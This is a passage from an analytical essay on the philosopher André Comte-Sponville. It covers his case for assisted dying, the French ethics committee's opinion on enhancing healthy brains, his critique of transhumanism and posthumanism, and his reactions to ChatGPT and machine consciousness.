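He gave his own argument about ten years later in "La clé des champs", an essay in *20 contributions pour mieux comprendre* (2023), a collection from ADMD, France's main association campaigning for assisted dying. The title, "the key to the fields", comes from Montaigne, who wrote that nature's kindest gift was to leave us free to go. Comte-Sponville began from the fact that suicide is not an offence in France, and asked why helping someone who has chosen it should be one. He held that people of sound mind have a human right to die.

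Comte-Sponville argued that most requests for help to die come from people who cannot act alone, because they are severely disabled or living in a hospital or care home. He was answering the objection that people who want to die don't need a doctor's permission. For those who cannot act alone, a ban on assistance is in practice a ban on suicide, and he thought they lost the freedom to end their lives just when they needed it most.

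His main example was Vincent Humbert. A road accident at twenty had left Humbert paralysed, blind and mute, able to communicate only by moving his right thumb. He asked to die, and his mother and a doctor helped him. Both faced serious charges, which the courts dropped. Comte-Sponville wrote that he would have done the same in Humbert's place or his mother's, though he did not claim that either had been right. He also wrote that no legislator or doctor was entitled to make the decision for him.

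He added that the Leonetti law, passed after this case, would not have helped Humbert, who was not dying and might have lived another sixty years. That is probably too strong, because Humbert was fed through a tube, and the dissent Comte-Sponville had supported held that patients could already ask for feeding to stop. But they would then face a slow death, which is not what Humbert was asking for.

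The association's full name refers to a right to die "in dignity", yet Comte-Sponville denied that dignity was the issue. He argued that if all human beings are equal in dignity, a bedridden or dying person has as much of it as a healthy one, but may lack freedom. The committee had also been wary of the word, and Opinion 121 noted that the two sides of the debate used it in quite different senses.

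He accepted several limits. Doctors and nurses should be able to refuse on grounds of conscience, as French law allows with abortion. There would have to be controls and procedures, and nobody should die to save the health system money. When a patient is in a coma, doctors should consult the family but not let them decide whether the patient lives or dies, and should rely on advance directives where they exist.

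The essay is consistent with his 2013 vote but goes further than the dissent. The minority had argued that the law was inconsistent, whereas Comte-Sponville claimed a right to die. If any person of sound mind has that right, it isn't clear why a doctor may help a patient in great pain but not a healthy person who is tired of life. His examples all involve suffering or severe disability, so he evidently had a narrower law in mind, but the argument from freedom alone doesn't justify that limit.

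He also only partly answered the majority's fear for vulnerable patients. Safeguards can stop doctors from killing people who want to live, but they are less useful to an old woman who comes to feel that she is a burden and ought to ask to die.

In February 2016, shortly before Comte-Sponville left the committee, a new French law gave patients access to deep and continuous sedation until death under certain conditions, but kept the ban on assisted dying. In 2022 the CCNE concluded that there was an ethical way to provide active assistance in dying, so long as the state also improved palliative care. This brought it closer to the position of the 2013 minority, but its conclusion concerned patients whose illness would kill them in the medium term, which would still have excluded Humbert.

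### What a philosopher could contribute

Five of Comte-Sponville's fellow committee members in 2008 also taught philosophy. The committee's philosophers did not all agree about assisted dying. Ali Benmakhlouf, a specialist in medieval Arabic philosophy and the committee's vice-president in 2013, was not among the eight dissenters, who included two doctors, a geneticist and a lawyer.

Comte-Sponville held that philosophy has no established results. On that view, a philosopher cannot tell the committee whether euthanasia is right the way a neurologist can tell it what a drug does to the brain. His four orders suggest that the philosopher's more modest job is to point out when a question that looks medical is really legal or moral, so that nobody treats expertise as an answer to it. This is an inference from his books, and he is not on record as saying it about his own work on the committee.

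Benmakhlouf described the task in similar terms. For the CCNE's thirtieth anniversary he edited *La bioéthique, pour quoi faire ?* (2013), a book of 71 contributions by past and present members. In the preface he wrote that people need scientific information to discuss medical ethics, but that the debate must not be limited to science or taken over by ideologues.

### Opinion 122 and the enhancement of healthy brains

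A 2011 law gave the committee the task of monitoring the ethics of neuroscience, and the committee then chose the subject of Opinion 122 itself. It adopted the opinion on 12 December 2013. The CCNE's *Recours aux techniques biomédicales en vue de « neuro-amélioration »* (2013) deals with people who are not ill but use drugs or medical devices to improve their mood or mental abilities. It leaves out education, diet and video games.

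Comte-Sponville was not in the working group of twelve that prepared the draft, nor was he one of the three outside experts the group heard. Benmakhlouf and the neurologist Marie-Germaine Bousser led the drafting, and the group included another philosopher, Claudine Tiercelin. As a committee member, Comte-Sponville could discuss the draft with the full committee, but what he said and how he voted are not public.

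The opinion begins with the question of whether anyone can separate enhancement from treatment. This is difficult even when doctors can measure a condition. For example, they used to diagnose high blood pressure from a reading of 160 and later lowered the threshold to 140. There is no such measure for the mind, and panels of experts decide what counts as a disorder. When a restless child takes Ritalin, it can be hard to tell whether the drug is treating an attention disorder or boosting a normal ability.

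The committee warned that enhancement could make being unenhanced feel like a new kind of lack, because people who believe they could feel or think better become less willing to put up with how they are. This resembles Comte-Sponville's long-standing argument that we make ourselves unhappy by desiring what we don't have. But the idea is old, and the resemblance is not evidence that he contributed to the text.

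The committee then looked at whether the drugs work and found the studies inconsistent and often contradictory. Methylphenidate, the active ingredient of Ritalin, seemed to help healthy people retain memories over long periods, but a review of 46 studies found no effect on their attention or mood. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, looked more effective, especially in sleep-deprived people. The committee also recalled the fashions for Valium in the 1970s and Prozac in the 1990s, which faded partly because doctors better understood the risks.

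Many people nevertheless took such drugs. The committee cited estimates that 8% to 25% of American students used them for enhancement at least once a year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Comité d'éthique alerte médecins et pouvoirs publics*. Bousser said France had no comparable studies.

The committee concluded that caution was necessary. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE recommande la prudence* reports that the committee wanted everyone, especially doctors, to know what was at stake. The committee thought that enhancement called into question the idea of medicine itself, because preventing and curing disease is different from making healthy people feel better.

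The argument about drugs depends on the evidence, so a safe and effective pill would weaken it. The argument about the purpose of medicine would still apply, but it is harder to defend because the committee admitted that nobody can draw a clear line between illness and health. The committee might have done better to ask what a drug does for a particular person, and at what risk, whether or not that person counts as ill.

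The committee returned to the subject in April 2026, when it and its sister committee for digital technology published *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (CCNE and CCNEN, 2026), on devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system, sometimes with the help of AI. The two committees saw real medical promise in these devices but judged their benefit outside medical use very uncertain at best.

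## How did he come to comment on technology and AI, and what has he said?

Comte-Sponville came to technology and AI through two jobs that require him to keep up with the news. He writes for *Challenges*, a French business weekly, and in 2021 he became director general of the Institut Diderot. *Challenges* asked him for an article on ChatGPT, and a lecture at the institute led him to write about transhumanism, the project of using technology to increase human capacities and escape disease, ageing and death.

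### The column and the institute

Comte-Sponville had a column in *Challenges* before he joined the Institut Diderot. When the Institut Diderot (2021) announced his appointment that April, it described him as an editorial writer for the magazine. He had started at the institute on 1 February to work out its strategy and new projects. He succeeded the philosopher Dominique Lecourt, who had launched the institute in 2009 with Jean-Claude Seys, its president.

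The theme of his first year was "the power of the uncertain", and the programme included race and decolonialism, pandemic statistics, fake news, and growth that serves the environment. AI was not among the main subjects, but the institute had long taken an interest in technology. Its catalogue, printed in the booklet *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain* (Besnier, 2023), includes the physicist Étienne Klein on nanotechnology and the engineer Luc Julia on why "artificial intelligence does not exist". Lecourt had written a book on the posthuman in 2003, and in 2019 he wrote the foreword to the institute's booklet on transhumanism by the philosopher Olivier Rey.

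Covéa, a group of mutual insurers, probably funds the institute. It published the 2021 announcement on its website, and Seys had earlier run the group. This is an inference, because the announcement gives no details of funding.

It is also uncertain whether Comte-Sponville still holds the post. He signed as director general in May 2023. In November 2026 the radio station RTL interviewed him about the coming presidential election, and RTL's *Mélenchon et Le Pen partagent "une nonchalance vis-à-vis de la dette publique"* (2026) introduces him only as a philosopher. This is weak evidence that he has left the post, since radio stations rarely list all of a guest's posts.

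### The foreword on posthumanism

The 2023 booklet contains a five-page foreword by Comte-Sponville and a lecture by Jean-Michel Besnier, the philosopher who had spoken at the CCNE's ethics conference in 2009. Besnier probably gave the lecture in the winter or spring before publication, because the audience discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022.

Comte-Sponville took his two main definitions, of transhumanism and posthumanism, from Besnier, after telling him in the discussion that he would have liked a clearer distinction between them. Besnier replied that transhumanists look for signs of a transition to an enhanced human being, while posthumanists think about the point at which humanity becomes something else. In the foreword, Comte-Sponville called posthumanism the final stage of transhumanism, the hope that enhancement will eventually create another species,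 or something that is not even alive, to replace us. He imagined that our successors might be cyborgs, genetically modified beings or software without a body. He admitted that people still use the two words in different ways.

He then compared this hope with Nietzsche's idea of the superhuman. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra teaches that man exists only to be surpassed, and that the superhuman will see man as man sees the ape, as a joke or a painful embarrassment. Comte-Sponville asked why man should not be surpassed, if the result is better. But he also asked who would decide what was better, and by what values, since Nietzsche wanted to overturn all values. And he asked who would benefit, since Nietzsche thought the change would require "a new species of philosophers and leaders".

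Anyone proposing to enhance human beings should have to say who decides and who benefits. The question about values applies more to Nietzsche than to transhumanists, most of whom want health, a long life and a good memory, which nearly everyone already values. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, thought the resemblance to Nietzsche was superficial, because Nietzsche was interested in the personal growth of exceptional individuals, not in technology. Comte-Sponville partly conceded this, writing that posthumanism today owes less to Nietzsche than to rapid progress in science, especially where nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science meet.

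He suggested calling the result "cybereugenics" (*cybereugénisme*). Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and some governments sterilised people by force. When an audience member asked whether posthumanism was a modernised Nazism, Besnier saw some likeness in the wish to make a new man, but pointed out that transhumanists are usually libertarians who want no state at all. He thought Jürgen Habermas's term "liberal eugenics" fitted them better, because it describes a market in which the rich buy improvements for themselves.

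Comte-Sponville's word doesn't show which kind of eugenics he meant. It also fits changes to an embryo's genes better than it fits brain implants, because only the genetic changes can pass to later generations, which is what eugenicists wanted.

He also agreed with Besnier that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment. For Besnier, progress is continuous and preserves humanity's chances, while transhumanists are waiting for a break, such as the arrival of a self-aware AI. Comte-Sponville added that their project would have frightened Diderot. This is doubtful, since a doctor in *D'Alembert's Dream*, which Diderot wrote in 1769, proposes crossing humans with goats to breed tireless servants. Condorcet, another Enlightenment philosopher, thought that medicine could lengthen human life with no limit that anyone could name.

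### The humanism of finitude

At the end of the foreword, Comte-Sponville turned to Montaigne, who had quoted Seneca's line that man is a vile and abject thing unless he rises above humanity. Montaigne thought the desire to rise above humanity was useful but absurd. He called the attempt "impossible and monstrous", since nobody can make a handful bigger than the hand or take a stride longer than their legs allow.

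Comte-Sponville replied that "impossible" is less and less true. He said we must decide whether it is monstrous, each of us as a moral question and all of us together through politics and law, if possible for the whole world.

Comte-Sponville himself chose a "humanism of finitude", which accepts human limits. He rejected the transhumanist wish to surpass man and, even more strongly, the posthumanist wish to abolish him. He preferred Montaigne's view that nothing is so beautiful and legitimate as to play the man well and properly. He called this true humanism and the opposite of barbarism, his usual word for letting a lower order, such as technology, rule a higher one.

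Montaigne supports Comte-Sponville's position less than he seems to. In the *Essays*, he goes on to say that man will rise above himself if God lends him a hand, so he was objecting to people who try to do it by their own strength. As an atheist, Comte-Sponville has to leave God's help out. Montaigne also meant his images of hands and legs to show that rising above ourselves unaided is impossible. Comte-Sponville accepts that it is increasingly possible, so he needs another reason to think it wrong, and he mostly states his preference. That is honest and fits his view that the choice belongs to everyone, but the foreword gives readers who would like to live to 150 little reason to change their minds.

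His division of the decision between morality and law is more useful. Someone can refuse a drug on principle, but it takes a law to stop a clinic from editing embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. So national laws can at least punish offenders after the fact. But researchers and patients can travel to countries with weaker rules, which is a good reason to want a worldwide agreement.

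The humanism of finitude also needs a way to tell treatment from enhancement, but Comte-Sponville's foreword offers no rule for hard cases. Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, told Besnier that his glasses, artificial hip, implants and stents already made him feel like an enhanced man. Besnier answered that these had only repaired him by restoring what is normal for the species, whereas bat genes that let him find his way by echo would enhance him. Besnier was less sure about pacemakers, and thought that enhancement grows out of repair. The CCNE had run into the same difficulty in its opinion on healthy brains. Vaccines are also hard to classify, since they give healthy people a resistance they didn't have before.

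His friend Luc Ferry, the former education minister, drew the line elsewhere. In *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016), Ferry distinguished biological transhumanism, which would improve people and lengthen their lives but leave them human, from posthumanism, whose supporters hope to merge people with machines. He saw biological enhancement as part of the humanist tradition of Condorcet and wanted governments to regulate it without banning it, but he was hostile to posthumanism.

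The two friends therefore reject the replacement of humanity but disagree about the steps before it. Comte-Sponville's phrase "final stage" suggests that enhancement leads to replacement, but a patient who wants a drug against ageing need not want a new species. In the lecture, Besnier described the view of Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur with whom he had written a book, that we must get on the AI train or become the "chimpanzees of the future". That view is a better reason to worry, because if enough people believe it, many will enhance themselves just to avoid falling behind.

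That is a strong argument for regulation, which Ferry also wants, but it doesn't show that every enhancement is a step towards abolishing humanity. Claude Habib, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne-Nouvelle, said in the discussion that the promise is hard to refuse because nobody wants to suffer, grow old or be ill. Ferry's position also takes better account of this.

### Ecologists, immortality and the body

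In his lecture, Besnier had mentioned transhumanists together with some ecological thinkers, including Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers. He argued that both wanted to end human dominance, the transhumanists because they find humans inadequate and the ecological thinkers because they find humans harmful.

Besnier's booklet records that Ariel Kyrou, a journalist and essayist who specialises in new technologies, objected to this grouping. Kyrou argued that these ecologists take limits seriously and want to return to the body and the rest of nature, while transhumanists want to abolish limits and merge with their own machines. Besnier agreed that it would be wrong to confuse the two groups but still saw a kinship. His example was the extropians, a transhumanist movement from the 1990s with some ideas that resemble schemes for cooling the planet, such as using small mirrors to deflect sunlight.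 Kyrou replied that many of the thinkers he had named oppose such schemes.

Comte-Sponville agreed with both men. He called transhumanists extreme technophiles and said many ecologists are, "unfortunately in my view", technophobes. But he thought most people in both camps were antihumanists. Among ecologists, he cited Yves Paccalet's book *L'humanité disparaîtra, bon débarras !* ("Humanity will disappear, good riddance!"), which he said was not a bad book. He said posthumanists also believe that humanity will disappear, and so much the better. He joked that this left plenty of work for the few remaining humanists.

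The comparison fits Paccalet's title and people who actually look forward to our replacement, but it is much less fair to the thinkers Kyrou had named. Latour wanted people to take other living things into account in politics, which doesn't require anyone to disappear. Comte-Sponville gave no evidence that "most" ecologists are antihumanists. But his regret about technophobia shows that he was not attacking technology in general.

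He also described an earlier debate with Alexandre, whose book *La mort de la mort* had predicted the end of death. Comte-Sponville told him this was idiotic, because whatever doctors achieve, a person will still die if he is shot in the head, drowns or burns. Alexandre eventually replied that the only way to be truly immortal is to dematerialise, by turning the program in the brain into digital files and storing them in the cloud.

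Comte-Sponville was right that medicine can't make anyone immortal, but it could still make life much longer. If the yearly risk of death stayed at one in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in France, people would live for 2,000 years on average. Uploading a mind wouldn't remove the risk either, since the servers storing the files could burn. It is also unclear whether the copy would be the same person, especially if the original were still alive.

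This debate led him to ask Besnier whether transhumanism is at heart a hatred of the body, and therefore of death, finitude and even the sex we are born with, which nobody chooses. He thought that people who want to choose their gender refuse the body in the same way. That comparison is weak, because someone who changes their body to live in it more happily hasn't refused to have one. Neither has someone who takes a drug against ageing. The charge applies much better to people who want to upload themselves.

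### What he said about ChatGPT

In the same discussion, Comte-Sponville said that when *Challenges* asked him for an article on ChatGPT, he asked ChatGPT to write it. He found the result very flat but not stupid. He thought the editors would have considered the first sentence perfectly good and decided from the rest that he was short of inspiration. He then asked for a love poem, giving a few details about the person it was for, and thought the result was neither a masterpiece nor absurd.

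He found this very troubling. In his view, ChatGPT can't read or write, because it has no consciousness, yet it does the job ("il fait le travail").

Besnier, the lecturer, said that chatbots produce only signals, while people exchange signs. Comte-Sponville found the distinction illuminating but wanted to hear more, and asked how a machine working only with signals could write a passable article. Besnier explained that a sign invites a reply, while a signal, like a red light, triggers a behaviour. He thought that ChatGPT merely calculates which word is likely to follow another, and that its words give an impression of intelligence though there is none.

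Comte-Sponville made only two requests and was the only judge of the results, so this was a weak test. Still, "flat but not stupid" fairly described much of what ChatGPT wrote in early 2023, though it is now badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do. By late 2026 the best systems could complete long software projects on their own and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so his remark that the machine does the job is truer now than when he made it.

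His claim that it can't read or write is harder to assess, because it assumes reading requires consciousness. The best-known argument for something like this comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding the language. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and symbols. If they are right, a machine might understand a text even though none of its parts do, and whether it also feels anything would be a separate question.

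French philosophers are still arguing about AI. The online magazine La Vie des idées (2026) reviewed a philosophical introduction to language models that examines whether they understand what they say and criticises hasty accounts in the media. One of the introduction's main targets is a book by Luc Julia with the same title as Comte-Sponville's booklet for the Institut Diderot.

Scientists have not settled the question of consciousness either. Soffer (2026) reports in *L’intelligence artificielle pourrait-elle être consciente?* that some tie it closely to the biological brain, while others think it depends mainly on how a system processes information, in which case a machine could in principle have it. Soffer notes that the word can mean subjective experience, self-awareness or the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts. Comte-Sponville didn't say which he meant. He was talking about ChatGPT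 as he had found it and didn't claim that no machine could ever be conscious.

His views on AI's dangers, its effect on jobs and how governments should regulate it are harder to document. In the foreword, he wanted worldwide law on human enhancement, not AI, and he mentioned software only as one form our successors might take. His columns in *Challenges* are the most likely place to find more.

In the autumn of 2026 he discussed other subjects on television and radio. In *Filosofie en literatuur als levenslessen*, the Dutch journalist Raymond van den Boogaard (2026) describes him presenting a new book, *Philosopher à la française*, on the television book programme *La grande librairie*. He argued there that structuralists such as Foucault and Derrida had helped to dry up French cultural life. A few weeks later he told RTL that he feared a "second round of hatred" between Marine Le Pen and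 Jean-Luc Mélenchon in the 2027 presidential election.
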